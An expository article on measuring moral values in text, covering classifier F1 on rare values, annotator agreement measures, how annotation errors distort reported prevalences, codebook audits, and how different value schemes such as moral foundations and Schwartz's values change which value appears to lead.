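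More context didn't clearly help either. In the loan example, an annotator has to read past "Tell your brother this week" to recognize it as an appeal to honesty. But when Yeste and Rosso gave the classifier the two previous sentences and their labels, its macro-F1 rose only from 0.315 to 0.317. They trained each system three times from different random starting points, and the added context raised the score in some runs and lowered it in others.

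Context may still be useful. The classifier was trained with the correct labels for previous sentences but tested with predicted ones, so it may have learned to rely on labels that were less reliable in the test. Yeste and Rosso also supplied only earlier sentences, whereas the helpful sentence in the loan example came afterwards. The reference labels may limit the measured benefit too, since the annotators worked mainly sentence by sentence. If they left a sentence unlabelled because its value was clear only from the paragraph, a classifier that found the value would be marked wrong.

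Adding LIWC raised the single-sentence classifier's score by about 0.005, also too little to distinguish from chance. Word lists help most with values that have a distinctive vocabulary, and the encoder already detects those.

### Why rare and neighbouring values keep scores low

Humility appears in only 31 of the 14,569 test sentences. A classifier that found all 31 but wrongly assigned humility to 1 percent of the other sentences would produce about 145 false labels. Fewer than one in five of its humility labels would be correct, and its F1 would be about 0.30. The single-sentence classifier's actual F1 for humility was 0.021.

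Macro-F1 gives the 31 sentences that express humility as much weight as the 1,151 that express societal security. Perfect labels for humility alone would raise the average by about 0.05, a larger gain than the lower threshold produced across all nineteen values. The eight values found in fewer than 2 percent of sentences averaged an F1 of 0.238, compared with 0.402 for the six found in more than 4 percent.

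MoVa's ethnographic passages are an even more extreme case, since only seven of the 2,436 are labelled with Curry's fairness domain. The prompt with definitions ranked these seven very well, with an AUC of 0.96. But Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that each domain would be assigned to about 5 percent of the passages, or roughly 122. Even if those included all seven, F1 could not exceed 0.11. A low F1 for a rare category may therefore reflect the threshold more than the model's ability to recognise the category.

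Rarity can also distort comparisons between groups of texts. Yeste and Rosso's classifier scored 0.254 on sentences originally written in English and 0.320 on translated ones, but only 28 percent of the English sentences express any value, compared with 54 percent of the translated ones. When the researchers compared sets with similar numbers of values per sentence, the difference in scores disappeared.

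Rarity isn't the only difficulty, because some rare values are easy to find and some common ones are hard.

| Value | Share of test sentences | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Universalism: nature | 2.0% | 0.578 |
| Tradition | 1.4% | 0.466 |
| Self-direction: action | 3.5% | 0.218 |
| Conformity: interpersonal | 1.3% | 0.151 |
| Humility | 0.2% | 0.021 |

Writers who care about nature tend to mention the climate, pollution or conservation. But writers who defend self-direction, a person's freedom to act, might be discussing shop hours, divorce or planning permission, so a classifier can't rely on a small set of words to recognise this value. More labelled examples would probably help a classifier recognise humility, but they might help less with self-direction.

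A classifier can also confuse neighbouring values. If it chooses benevolence where the reference label is universalism, it misses one value and wrongly assigns another, which lowers the F1 of both. Yeste and Rosso tested whether values closer together on Schwartz's circle are confused more often. After adjusting for how often the classifier made errors on each value, they found that the ten pairs it confused most were on average 3.3 steps apart, compared with 5.0 expected by chance. But across all 171 pairs, the correlation between distance and confusion was only −0.18, so closeness on the circle explains a small part of the errors.

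### Which language models have researchers tested?

Yeste and Rosso's single-sentence study seems to conflict with MoVa on whether trained encoders or prompted models are better. Its best single language model, Gemma 2 9B with 20 examples and a filter, scored 0.238, far below the encoders. Two versions of Gemma combined scored 0.277.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of tests and models. Yeste and Rosso trained their encoders on the same kind of sentences they tested them on, which is also the situation in which Mformer beat the prompt. They used only open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so that everything would fit on one inexpensive graphics card. The smaller open models also did worse in MoVa, where Llama 3.1 8B scored below GPT-4o-mini on all five foundations in the Reddit corpus.

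Small models are also sensitive to the wording of the prompt. Across four prompts that phrased the same task differently and gave no examples, Ministral 8B's macro-F1 on the validation sentences ranged from 0.087 to 0.177. Prompts with one-line definitions of the values gave the best result for three of the four models.

None of the language models in these studies is newer than January 2025, so the scores are weak evidence of what the leading models of 2026 could do. Researchers have tested newer models on related tasks, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro on the NEVU benchmark, but NEVU has a longer list of values and also labels actors, so its scores can't be compared with 0.332. A fair comparison would require running a current model on the same 14,569 sentences, choosing its prompt on the validation set, and reporting F1 for each of the nineteen values.

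## How much do annotators disagree, and what do their errors do to the totals?

An F1 score measures how well a classifier matches human labels, which are assumed to be correct. But two people who label the same sentence separately often choose different values, and then no classifier can agree with both. A reader told that 12 percent of a model's replies appeal to fairness therefore needs to know how far people agree on what counts as fairness, and how much the annotator's mistakes raised or lowered that figure.

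### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of texts on which two annotators give the same answer, but it overstates agreement on rare labels. Suppose two annotators each mark humility in 20 of 1,000 texts, but only 8 texts are marked by both. They disagree about 24 texts and agree about the other 976, so their raw agreement is 97.6 percent. Almost all of that agreement is on texts that neither annotator marked.

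Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, *p*ₒ, with the agreement *p*ₑ that the two would reach if each kept the same rate of labelling but scattered the labels at random:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For humility, two annotators labelling at random would both answer "yes" for 0.02 × 0.02 of the texts and "no" for 0.98 × 0.98, so the agreement expected by chance, *p*ₑ, is 0.961 and kappa is only 0.39.

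| Label (invented counts) | A marks | B marks | Both mark | Raw agreement | Kappa | PABAK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 500 | 500 | 488 | 97.6% | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Humility | 20 | 20 | 8 | 97.6% | 0.39 | 0.95 |
| Humility, if B never uses the label | 20 | 0 | 0 | 98.0% | 0 | 0.96 |

The last column is the prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK). It sets chance agreement at one half for any yes-or-no label, so it equals 2*p*ₒ − 1. Researchers who study moral language often prefer it. *Acquiring Background Knowledge to Improve Moral Value Prediction* (2017) used it for 4,191 tweets about Hurricane Sandy because each moral foundation was absent from most of them. *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (2022) reports both kappa and PABAK but relies on PABAK, because most of the kappas were low and moral language was rare in the comments.

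They have a point, since a few texts can greatly change the kappa of a rare label. But in the table, PABAK is the same for humility as for care, even though the annotators both marked only 8 of the 32 texts that either marked for humility. It even rises slightly when one annotator stops using the label. A reader who sees a high PABAK for a rare value should also look for the kappa.

Krippendorff's alpha follows the same logic but copes with many annotators who have each labelled a different part of the collection:

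α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. When a text can have several labels, annotators can partly disagree. Tamme, Hantel and Schepers (2026), in *Who Writes the Codebook?*, measure this with the MASI distance. They divide the number of labels both annotators used by the number either used, multiply by a weight, and subtract the result from 1. The weight is 1 if the sets are identical, 2/3 if one contains the other, and 1/3 if they overlap but neither contains the other. Sets with no labels in common have a distance of 1. In the loan advice, "honesty, security, care" and "honesty, security" would be 0.56 apart, while "honesty, security" and "honesty, care" would be 0.89 apart.

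### How far people agree about values

For the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus, *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) calculated alpha separately for each foundation. Agreement was low to moderate for all five, and noticeably lower for authority, loyalty and purity than for care and fairness. The paper takes this as a sign that those three are more subjective. Rarity may also contribute, because the same three are the least common foundations in the Reddit corpus, and chance correction lowers agreement scores most for rare labels. *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (2023), which combines the two corpora, describes the PABAK values of both as "relatively medium".

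Agreement depends on the texts as much as on the categories. *The Moral Foundations Weibo Corpus* (2024) reports agreement by topic for Chinese social media posts. Kappa reached 0.92 for posts about protecting animals and was high for about half of the topics. It was lower for the rest, which the paper attributes to vaguer posts and differences between the annotators. A single kappa for a whole corpus can hide this variation, and it may be a poor guide to how people would label sermons or chatbot replies.

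*Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026) has the clearest figures for Schwartz's values. Two of twelve annotators read each of 1,000 short Russian texts and chose the most prominent of the ten values, with definitions and examples available throughout. The two chose the same value for 62.4 percent of the texts, a kappa of 0.58. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is close to the raw figure because two people choosing at random among ten values would agree only about a tenth of the time.

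The texts already had a reference label on which two language models had agreed. Both readers confirmed it for 611 texts, one reader did for 339, and neither did for 50. In the paper's breakdown by value, at least one reader confirmed the label for 88 to 99 percent of the texts. That test is generous, since a text passes even if one of its two readers rejects the label. The figures also imply that the two readers agreed on a different value for only 13 of the 50 texts that failed. So most of the disagreement was between a first choice and an alternative, and an annotator allowed to assign two values might have assigned both.

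### Mistakes or different readings?

Disagreement can be treated as error, to be reduced by clearer rules, more training and a vote. There is good evidence that training helps. The political scientist Tom Hunter wrote a codebook for statements in which politicians claim or share credit for European summits. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, note that his coders reached an alpha of 0.78 after several rounds of practice and revision, while independent coders who had only the published codebook reached about 0.43. Apparently the codebook left out much of what the trained coders knew.

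The other way is to treat disagreement as information about the text and its readers. In the invented sentence "She took the better job abroad and left her parents in the village," one reader sees a failure of loyalty to family and another sees achievement, and the wording supports both readings. *Learning Moral Diversity* models the individual annotators' perspectives, where most studies would train on the majority's answer. The Reddit corpus records each annotator's religion, politics, income and own answers to a moral foundations questionnaire, among other things, so that researchers can test whether people with different backgrounds read the same comment differently.

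Some disagreements between annotators are mistakes, and others reflect different readings of the text. Having annotators label the same texts again a month later would separate some of these cases, because they will often change an answer that was a slip but repeat one that reflects a settled reading. Higher agreement after training shows only that the annotators have learned the same convention, which could exclude a reading that ordinary people would find natural.

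The rule researchers use to combine several annotators' labels into one changes the totals. The Weibo corpus keeps a label if at least two of three annotators chose it, while the Mformer paper counts a foundation as present if even one annotator did. For example, three annotators might look for loyalty in 100 texts, with all three finding it in 10, exactly two in another 10, and only one in another 20. The Weibo rule would then count loyalty in 20 texts, and the Mformer rule would count it in 40.

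| Rule | Reported prevalence of loyalty |
|---|---|
| At least one annotator | 40% |
| At least two | 20% |
| All three | 10% |
| Average share of annotators | 23% |

The average keeps the most information, because it lets a text count as two thirds loyal. Few published tables use it.

Disagreement also limits how well a model can score. In *Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?* (2026), six experts each chose the most prominent values in 12 interviews with people from China, and the majority vote determined the top three for each interview. The researchers then scored each expert against the others. This gives a human ceiling, and a model that reaches it does about as well as another expert would.

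### A person and a model code the same answers

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) compares a human coder with a language model on 1,500 survey answers. English-speaking crowdworkers in 75 countries had written a few sentences of instructions for an AI model. The codebook was based on a scheme derived from Schwartz's values, with some codes added or changed to suit chatbots. One researcher and the model each coded every answer, and a second person coded a tenth of them.

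On the tenth of the answers that both people coded, their average kappa was 0.49, and the human–model kappa was 0.55. Across all the answers, the main coder and the model reached 0.51. These figures don't establish that the model is as good as a second person, because the main coder had seen the model's labels before her full pass and noticed that they had made her more alert to requests for obedience. The second coder hadn't seen them, so the 0.49 is less affected by the model's labels.

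The two people disagreed because they had stable but different ideas of what a few codes meant, such as the one for helpfulness, friendship and love. Their disagreements were consistent, as differences in perspective would be, but concerned the codebook rather than what the respondents had said, so they fit neither of the views above very well. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale think discussion would have settled much of the disagreement.

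The human coder and the model shared nine of their ten most common values, but the model assigned labels more freely, so its counts were higher throughout. The human coder marked 729 answers as requests for truthfulness and 348 as requests for helpfulness or friendship, the next most common value. If the model had assigned every value except truthfulness twice as often as the person did, the same ten values would still have ranked highest, in the same order. The similarity between the lists is therefore very weak evidence for any particular percentage, though it is good evidence that truthfulness leads by a wide margin.

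The single mismatch is also unsurprising. The value in tenth place had 155 requests, and the next three had 140, 131 and 131, so a couple of dozen labels could change which values make the list. Usefulness, politeness and safety are within 15 answers of each other, so their order means little.

The prompt may have caused some of the extra labels. Its instructions were to code only what was clearly present, but its worked example broke this rule. The sample answer was a request for an AI that makes life easier for everyone and tells the truth, yet the sample coding marked ambition and intelligence as unwanted and quoted a remark against them that wasn't in the answer. A model that followed the example over the instructions would code values that nobody had mentioned.

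Counting mentions can also hide whether people support or reject a value. In the study, the code for whether AI should take positions and influence users appears in 282 answers, which would make it the seventh most mentioned value, but 265 of those answers reject it. Even two coders who agree perfectly on the label "truthful" could be merging different requests. Among the people who asked for truthfulness, some wanted cited sources, some wanted every side of the question, and some wanted unpopular facts.

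### How errors change a total

A simple formula links an annotator's errors to the prevalence it reports:

observed prevalence = true prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − true prevalence) × false-positive rate

Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of texts expressing a value that the annotator correctly labels with it. The false-positive rate is the share of texts without the value that the annotator labels as having it.

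Suppose 50 of an author's 1,000 replies express humility, a true prevalence of 5 percent. An annotator with a sensitivity of 80 percent finds 40 of them. If its false-positive rate is 10 percent, it also wrongly labels 95 of the other 950 replies as expressing humility, so it reports a prevalence of 13.5 percent. About 70 percent of its humility labels are wrong. With a false-positive rate of 5 percent, it would report a prevalence of 8.75 percent.

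| Author | True prevalence | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Observed prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 80% | 10% | 13.5% |
| B | 5% | 80% | 5% | 8.75% |
| C | 10% | 80% | 5% | 12.5% |
| D | 60% | 80% | 10% | 52% |

Authors A and B express humility equally often, but A appears to express it about 50% more often than B. A habit that misleads the annotator, such as opening replies with "I may be wrong, but" as a courtesy, is enough to cause this. Author C expresses humility twice as often as A but appears to express it less often.

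When a value is rare, false positives distort its total far more than misses do. If 5 percent of texts truly express the value, raising the false-positive rate by one percentage point raises the total by 0.95 points, while raising sensitivity by one point raises it by only 0.05. Most values are rare in most collections. *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) uses news articles and manifestos in which a sentence has an average of 0.58 labels spread over nineteen values, so the average value appears in about 3 percent of sentences.

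Errors also flatten a profile. They cancel out at one particular prevalence, where false alarms exactly replace misses:

*p* = *f* / (1 − *s* + *f*)

Here *s* is sensitivity and *f* is the false-positive rate. If *s* is 80 percent and *f* is 10 percent, the balance point is one third. The annotator overstates any value rarer than that and understates any value more common, as it does for author D. Two authors with different priorities will therefore look more alike than they are, even when the annotator's error rates are the same for both.

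Anyone who knows the error rates can run the formula backwards:

true prevalence = (observed prevalence − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

For author A this gives (13.5 − 10) / (80 − 10), or 5 percent, which is the correct figure. But the result is sensitive to small errors in the estimated false-positive rate. If a researcher had estimated that rate at 8 percent instead of 10, the answer would be 7.6 percent. Estimating a rate of about 10 percent to within one percentage point, with 95 percent confidence, requires checking about 3,500 texts that lack the value. A researcher comparing authors would have to do this separately for each one, because the false-positive rate may differ between them. Few studies check anywhere near that many texts.

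### Does rough writing look less moral?

Human posts are full of typos and half-finished sentences, and chatbot replies mostly aren't. If annotator models judged rough writing to be morally worse, they would favour chatbots in any comparison of the two. The detailed results in *Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) suggest the opposite, although the paper seems at first to have found this bias.

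One study used 17 sentences about actions that range from donating a kidney to selling fake cancer medicine, and made four versions of each with more and more grammatical errors. People rated the morality of the action and the grammar of the sentence in separate surveys, and the two ratings were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.05). The ratings from several open models were clearly related, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.46 for two Gemma and two Qwen models. The large closed models didn't show this.

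A correlation alone doesn't show which rating is at fault. One sentence in the paper says worse grammar leads to worse moral ratings, but the breakdown contradicts it.

| Model | Its moral ratings against people's ratings of: morality / grammar | Its grammar ratings against people's ratings of: morality / grammar |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.97 / 0.06 | 0.45 / 0.72 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.98 / 0.05 | 0.37 / 0.84 |
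| Gemma 2 9B | 0.91 / 0.05 | 0.37 / 0.48 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.98 / 0.06 | 0.40 / 0.80 |

The models' moral ratings closely followed people's, and grammatical errors didn't affect them. But the models' grammar ratings partly depended on the morality of the action described. For example, the smaller Qwen model gave a grammatically correct sentence about a parent who abandons children at a rest stop a grammar score of −3.77, on a scale from −10 to 10. When Cho and colleagues suppressed the direction in the model's internal activations that corresponds to morality, its grammar ratings moved closer to people's, which is further evidence that morality had distorted them.

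This study therefore doesn't show that typos make human text look less moral. Such a bias is still possible, but it is only an inference. The 17 actions are mostly extreme, and spelling errors that don't affect how a model rates selling fake medicine might affect its judgment when the moral content is faint. The models also rated how good an action is, which is a different task from deciding whether a text appeals to loyalty. Researchers could easily test for the bias by correcting only the spelling and grammar of a few hundred human posts, having the same model label both versions, and comparing the totals.

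The finding suggests a different danger, also untested. A researcher who worries about polish may have a model score each text's writing quality and then adjust for the scores. If the model marks down the grammar of texts about cruelty, the adjustment will remove some of the moral difference the researcher wanted to measure.

### Is the codebook at fault?

A model may disagree with a reference label because the model misapplied a clear rule, because the rule is unclear, or because the label is wrong. Tai and Li propose an audit that tries to find out which cause applies before anyone labels the full collection.

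1. Run the model on a sample with reference labels, and pick out the category with a clearly lower F1 than the rest, or the one with the largest gap between precision and recall.
2. Find the categories with which the model confuses it.
3. Read five to ten of the affected texts next to the codebook and decide where the fault lies.
4. Rewrite only the entries whose wording is to blame, one at a time.
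5. Compare the old and new codebooks on texts that played no part in the first four steps.

The auditors can reach a fourth verdict at the reading stage, that the codebook never settled the question and someone would have to make a new substantive decision. In that case they do not change the wording.

Tai and Li tried the audit on two political codebooks with Llama 3.3 70B as the annotator. One sorts news reports of violence in Pakistan into twelve types. Its weakest category was "other", which the codebook defined mainly by what it excluded, and the entry for assassination didn't clearly require that the attacker had singled out the victim. On the held-out texts, rewording both entries raised the F1 for "other" from 0.43 to 0.54 and the F1 for riots, whose entry hadn't changed, from 0.73 to 0.77. The model also missed many government attacks on civilians, but coders had labeled these inconsistently,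 giving different labels to near-identical reports of soldiers destroying suspected militants' houses. Tai and Li were right to leave that entry unchanged, since new wording could only have taught the model to copy the inconsistency.

In the other codebook, Hunter's, the rules for "must" and "should" statements conflicted, so the model put many statements that gave someone credit into the category for plain description. Of the 70 statements it labeled descriptive, 29 belonged elsewhere. Its sensitivity was 82 percent and its false-positive rate about 24 percent. In the audit sample, the model labeled 41 percent of statements descriptive, when only 29 percent were. In Hunter's full collection, 60.5 percent are descriptive, and the formula predicts that the same error rates would give a reported figure of about 59 percent, which is almost correct.

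Some repairs helped only one model. A change to the entry for shared credit, based on the errors of another model, Gemma, raised Gemma's F1 for that category by 0.044 on the held-out texts but lowered Llama's by 0.029. Tai and Li caution that a higher score shows only that the new wording helps a model reproduce the reference labels. People would have to apply both versions to show whether the new one is clearer to them.

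Value schemes have the weaknesses this audit tests for. "No value" is a fallback category, and few codebooks define when a sentence has too little content to count. Written guidance does help. When Yeste and Rosso added two short passages to the input, containing definitions, coding advice or contrasts between values, every family of models improved.

Tai and Li also replace the category names with codes such as L001 to see whether the labels change. The names weren't the problem in their two cases, but they could well be in schemes that give everyday words a narrower meaning, such as "family" in Morality as Cooperation and "duty" in Gert's rules. If hiding the name "family" changed which passages a model put in that category, the model had probably been using the everyday meaning of the word. The audit would need some adapting for schemes that allow several labels per text, because both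 political codebooks assign exactly one. With several labels, a missed "care" and a false "fairness" in the same reply may be unrelated errors.

### When a model writes the codebook

Tamme and colleagues audit an earlier choice, which model creates the categories. In their eight-step procedure, researchers first fix the texts, how to divide them, and the sample from which every model builds its codebook. Each model then labels everything three times with its own codebook and three times with a shared one. Finally, the researchers compare the categories, the agreement and the spread of the labels, and relate any differences to the conclusions they want to draw.

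The study covered 668 workplace interviews, cut into 13,166 passages. Each of eight models from five companies wrote six codebooks, one per interview topic. The codebooks averaged 15 to 25 codes, depending on the model. Repeated runs of one model with its own codebook agreed well, with average alphas between 0.76 and 0.92. Different models using a shared codebook agreed less, at about 0.69.

These figures come from different codebooks, so the gap between them doesn't cleanly measure how much the choice of model matters. It does show why a stable result is only weak evidence of accuracy. A model that mislabels politeness as care will probably do so on every run, so its results will be very consistent. No human coded the interviews, so the study can't show which codebook was best.

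For the spread of labels, Tamme and colleagues use the effective number of codes, which is 2 to the power of the entropy:

*N* = 2^*H*, where *H* = −Σ *p*_c log₂ *p*_c

Here *p*_c is the share of all labels that belong to code *c*. Four codes with a quarter of the labels each give an effective number of 4, and a split of 85, 5, 5 and 5 percent gives 1.8. Applied to values, this number would summarize whether an author draws on many values or relies mostly on a few. But it also rises when annotators disagree about which label to use, so an author whose texts are hard to label can appear to draw on many values.

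An audit like this would suit inductive schemes such as Anthropic's because it would compare both the values that different companies' models extract and the totals they produce. If one model made autonomy its own category and another put it under respect, the reported prevalence of autonomy would depend on which model wrote the scheme, even if each model applied its scheme consistently.

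## Does the same text show different values under different schemes?

The choice of scheme can change the leading value even when every annotator follows the codebook perfectly. The table uses six invented sentences of advice, about accuracy, free choice, honesty, care, equal division and medical safety. It gives the most natural label for each under the five original moral foundations, Schwartz's ten values and the five top groups of Anthropic's taxonomy.

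| Sentence | MFT (five) | Schwartz (ten) | Anthropic (five groups) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Look up the population again, the figure in your draft is ten years old." | None | None | Epistemic |
| "It's your wedding, so invite whoever you like." | None | Self-direction | Personal |
| "Own up about the vase, your sister would rather hear the truth." | None | Benevolence | Social |
| "Sit with your dad tonight, he's frightened about the operation." | Care | Benevolence | Social |
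| "Split the prize money evenly, whoever scored the goals." | Fairness | Universalism | Social |
| "Never take those two tablets together, they can stop your breathing." | Care | Security | Protective |
| **Leading value** | Care (2) | Benevolence (2) | Social (3) |
| **Sentences without a label** | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Care ranks first under MFT and benevolence ranks first under Schwartz's list, but these similar-sounding results rest on different sentences. Only the sentence about the frightened father counts towards both. The warning about tablets counts as care under MFT because it prevents harm, and as security under Schwartz's list because it keeps someone safe.

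Annotators could disagree about some of these labels. One who regards all concealment as cheating would put the vase under fairness, and care and fairness would then tie. Another might place honesty among Anthropic's epistemic values, and the social group would then no longer lead.

Anthropic's five groups cover all six sentences, partly because the taxonomy came from chatbot replies and partly because the groups are broad. "Social" here includes a confession, a comforting visit and a rule for sharing money. If we used the taxonomy's 266 clusters instead, each sentence would probably fall into a different cluster, and no value would be more common than the others.

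### Why a crosswalk is rarely one to one

A crosswalk is a table that maps the categories of one scheme onto those of another. It lets researchers compare two studies without relabelling the texts. An obvious entry would map "care" in one scheme to "benevolence" in the other.

For the six sentences, that entry converts the two care labels into two benevolence labels, which matches the count in the Schwartz column. But it wrongly assigns benevolence to the sentence about the tablets and misses it in the one about the vase. A researcher who checked only the totals would think the crosswalk had worked.

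The sentence about the wedding has no MFT label, so no crosswalk can convert one into a Schwartz label. In the other direction, converting security to care works for the sentence about the tablets but not for "Keep three months' rent in the bank." Conversion is safest when one scheme's categories fit inside the other's, as most of Schwartz's nineteen values fit inside his ten.

Two datasets can use the same value names for different categories. Van der Meer and colleagues trained their value classifier on a combination of two datasets, one of short moral scenarios and one of arguments, both labelled with Schwartz's values and converted to the same ten names. A classifier trained on the scenarios reached a macro-F1 of 0.66 on other scenarios but 0.57 on the arguments. One trained on the arguments reached 0.76 on other arguments but 0.46 on the scenarios.

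Much of that drop may come from the change in the kind of text, but the labels also meant different things. A label on a scenario meant that the value was relevant, whether the action supported it or went against it.

### The same actions under two theories

*The Staircase of Ethics* (Wu, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) labels the same material under two theories, on a much larger scale than six sentences. The researchers had GPT-4o write moral dilemmas that get harder over five steps, and kept 3,302 after checking them by hand. In one, you are short of money and find a wallet full of cash. By the fourth step someone is threatening you for it, and by the fifth a police officer is demanding it.

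Each step offers two actions, for a total of 33,020. Three language models each labeled every action with one of six moral foundations, including liberty, and one of Schwartz's ten values. The final label was the one that at least two models chose, and people decided when all three differed.

The table ranks each scheme separately, so labels in the same row don't correspond.

| MFT label | Actions | Schwartz label | Actions |
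|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 12,489 | Benevolence | 8,709 |
| Liberty | 6,571 | Security | 6,005 |
| Fairness | 5,266 | Conformity | 4,714 |
| Loyalty | 5,161 | Universalism | 3,225 |
| Authority | 2,418 | Self-direction | 2,109 |
| Sanctity | 1,115 | Achievement | 2,105 |
| | | Tradition | 1,593 |
| | | Power | 1,592 |
| | | Stimulation | 1,543 |
| | | Hedonism | 1,488 |

The Schwartz counts add up to 33,083, 63 more than the number of actions, but this error is too small to affect the comparison.

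Liberty and self-direction both concern people making their own choices, but liberty has three times as many labels. Even if every action labeled self-direction was also labeled liberty, more than 4,400 liberty actions must have received some other Schwartz value. Converting liberty labels to self-direction would therefore be wrong for most liberty actions.

The labelling rule may explain part of this. An annotator in the six-sentence example could leave a sentence blank, but Wu and colleagues' annotators had to pick one value for every action. Keeping the money from the wallet serves the finder's own interests, and Schwartz has several categories for that while MFT has none. A model that must choose a foundation anyway might choose liberty. When a list lacks a suitable category, the nearest one then gets extra labels, which are much harder to notice than blanks.

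The labels are also only approximate, even though the counts are exact. The three models' totals for conformity ranged from 3,679 to 5,402. In a check of 120 dilemmas, graduate students judged the MFT labels appropriate about 80 percent of the time and the Schwartz labels about 84 percent. They saw the proposed label first, which makes agreement more likely than if they had chosen labels themselves.

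One dilemma that Wu and colleagues publish with all its labels raises further doubt about the labelling. For two of its ten actions, the three models each chose a different value, although the paper reports only about forty such disagreements in the whole collection. For another action, two models chose care, but the final label is liberty. This may be due to a rule that the two actions in a step must have different values, which would then have overridden the majority.

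### Grouping the values can change the leader

Suppose an annotator assigns 100 labels to a chatbot's replies (the counts are invented).

| Single value | Labels | Higher-order category | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 26 | Conservation | 26 |
| Benevolence | 22 | Self-transcendence | 42 |
| Universalism | 20 | | |
| Self-direction | 18 | Openness to change | 18 |
| Power and achievement | 14 | Self-enhancement | 14 |

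Security is the most common single value. When the values are grouped, self-transcendence is the most common by a wide margin, because it combines benevolence and universalism, while no other value from security's group appears in these data. One researcher could therefore correctly report that the chatbot mostly appeals to safety, and another that it mostly appeals to other people's welfare.

Grouping the values changes the leader in Wu and colleagues' data too, though in the opposite direction. Benevolence is the most common single value, but security, conformity and tradition total 12,312 labels, which puts conservation ahead of self-transcendence at 11,934. The lead is about 1 percent of all the actions, and it depends on the annotator. Self-transcendence leads by 12,770 to 11,725 in DeepSeek-V3's own labels, while conservation leads in those of GPT-4o-mini and GLM-4-Plus.

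Conservation also starts with an advantage over self-transcendence because it combines three values rather than two. Under MFT, by contrast, care has more labels than any two other foundations combined. Even the three "binding" foundations (loyalty, authority and sanctity) have only 8,694 labels in total.

A researcher can avoid some of these surprises by choosing which level of categories to compare before looking at the results. Security shouldn't appear in the same ranking as self-transcendence, because security is only part of a category and self-transcendence is a whole category.

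### Counting texts or counting labels

When values are grouped, the ranking can also depend on whether researchers count labels or texts. Suppose the 100 labels above come from replies that can each have several labels, but never the same one twice. If all 20 replies that express universalism also express benevolence, self-transcendence has 42 labels but appears in only 22 replies. Security appears in 26 replies, so it leads when researchers count replies, even though self-transcendence leads when they count labels.

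Within one collection, the two measures rank individual values in the same order as long as each value is counted at most once per text. They can still rank two authors differently by how much each stresses a value.

| Author (invented) | Replies | Labels in total | Replies with honesty | Share of replies | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 200 | 40 | 40% | 20% |
| B | 100 | 100 | 30 | 30% | 30% |

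Honesty appears more often in A's replies but makes up a larger share of B's labels. Shares of labels have a further drawback because they always add up to 100 percent. If A began to mention politeness in every reply, honesty's share of labels would fall to 13 percent even though A mentioned honesty as often as before.

Van der Meer and colleagues used shares of labels for their Reddit profiles, dividing each user's count for a value by the user's total across all values. This method suits a study of priorities because users who post constantly don't automatically score higher on every value. It would be much less suitable for a study of how often readers encounter a value.

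The method for comparing two finished profiles also matters. Suppose 51 percent of one user's labels are security and 49 percent are benevolence, while another user's figures are the reverse. A measure based on rank order would score the two profiles as complete opposites, while one based on the size of the differences would score them as nearly identical. Van der Meer and colleagues tried both kinds of measure, along with one that gives partial credit for values close together on Schwartz's circle.

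### One set of values, five theories

In *DailyDilemmas*, Chiu, Jiang and Choi (2024) used more than two schemes. They had GPT-4 write everyday dilemmas, such as whether to eat a dish you dislike when a friend has worked hard on it. GPT-4 then described a bad outcome for each choice, listed the people affected and named the values at stake for them. The final collection has 1,360 dilemmas and 301 different values.

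They sorted these values under five theories: MFT, the cultural dimensions of the World Values Survey (a long-running international survey of people's beliefs), Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of human needs, a list of virtues from Aristotle, and Robert Plutchik's classification of emotions. Plutchik's classification isn't a theory of values, though it includes categories such as trust.

| Theory | Prominent in the dilemmas | What six language models chose |
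|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey | The contrast between self-expression and survival | All favoured self-expression |
| Moral Foundations Theory | Fairness (35%) | Claude 3 Haiku and Mixtral leaned slightly against fairness, the others towards it |
| Maslow's needs | Self-esteem (over 40%), then safety | All tended to neglect safety |
| Aristotle's virtues | Truthfulness (over 50%) | Claude 3 Haiku and Mixtral leaned against truthfulness, the others towards it |
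| Plutchik's emotions | Trust | Similar choices on trust, slightly stronger for GPT-4-turbo and Llama 3 70B |

The middle column describes one collection of dilemmas with one set of values, but the leading category is fairness, self-esteem, truthfulness or trust, depending on the theory. A result such as "truthfulness makes up more than half" also depends on which other categories are on the list. Aristotle's virtues include few categories that fit values such as safety or privacy, which can raise truthfulness's share above what it would be in a longer list.

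A value can be common in the dilemmas without GPT-4 preferring it. Chiu and colleagues nevertheless infer GPT-4's preferences from the make-up of the dilemmas. For example, they take fairness being the most common foundation as evidence that GPT-4 strongly prefers it. But a dilemma needs a value on each side, so GPT-4 had to write about considerations that one of the two choices would sacrifice. The researchers also supplied the starting situations, picked ones on which people disagreed, and took 80 dilemmas from each of 17 topics.

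The last column is better evidence of preference, because the models had to give up one set of values to choose the other. The researchers counted how often a model chose the action linked to a value, subtracted how often it chose the alternative, and adjusted for how common the value was. Safety was the second most common of Maslow's needs in the dilemmas, yet every model tended to choose against it.

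Choices can also misrepresent a model's values. In the dinner example, eating the dish counts as respect for the friend's effort, but also as professionalism, because GPT-4 imagined that the guest would get food poisoning and need a doctor. A model that chose to eat the dish out of politeness would therefore also score for professionalism. Such errors may cancel out for values that appear in hundreds of dilemmas, but they make the figures for rare values unreliable.

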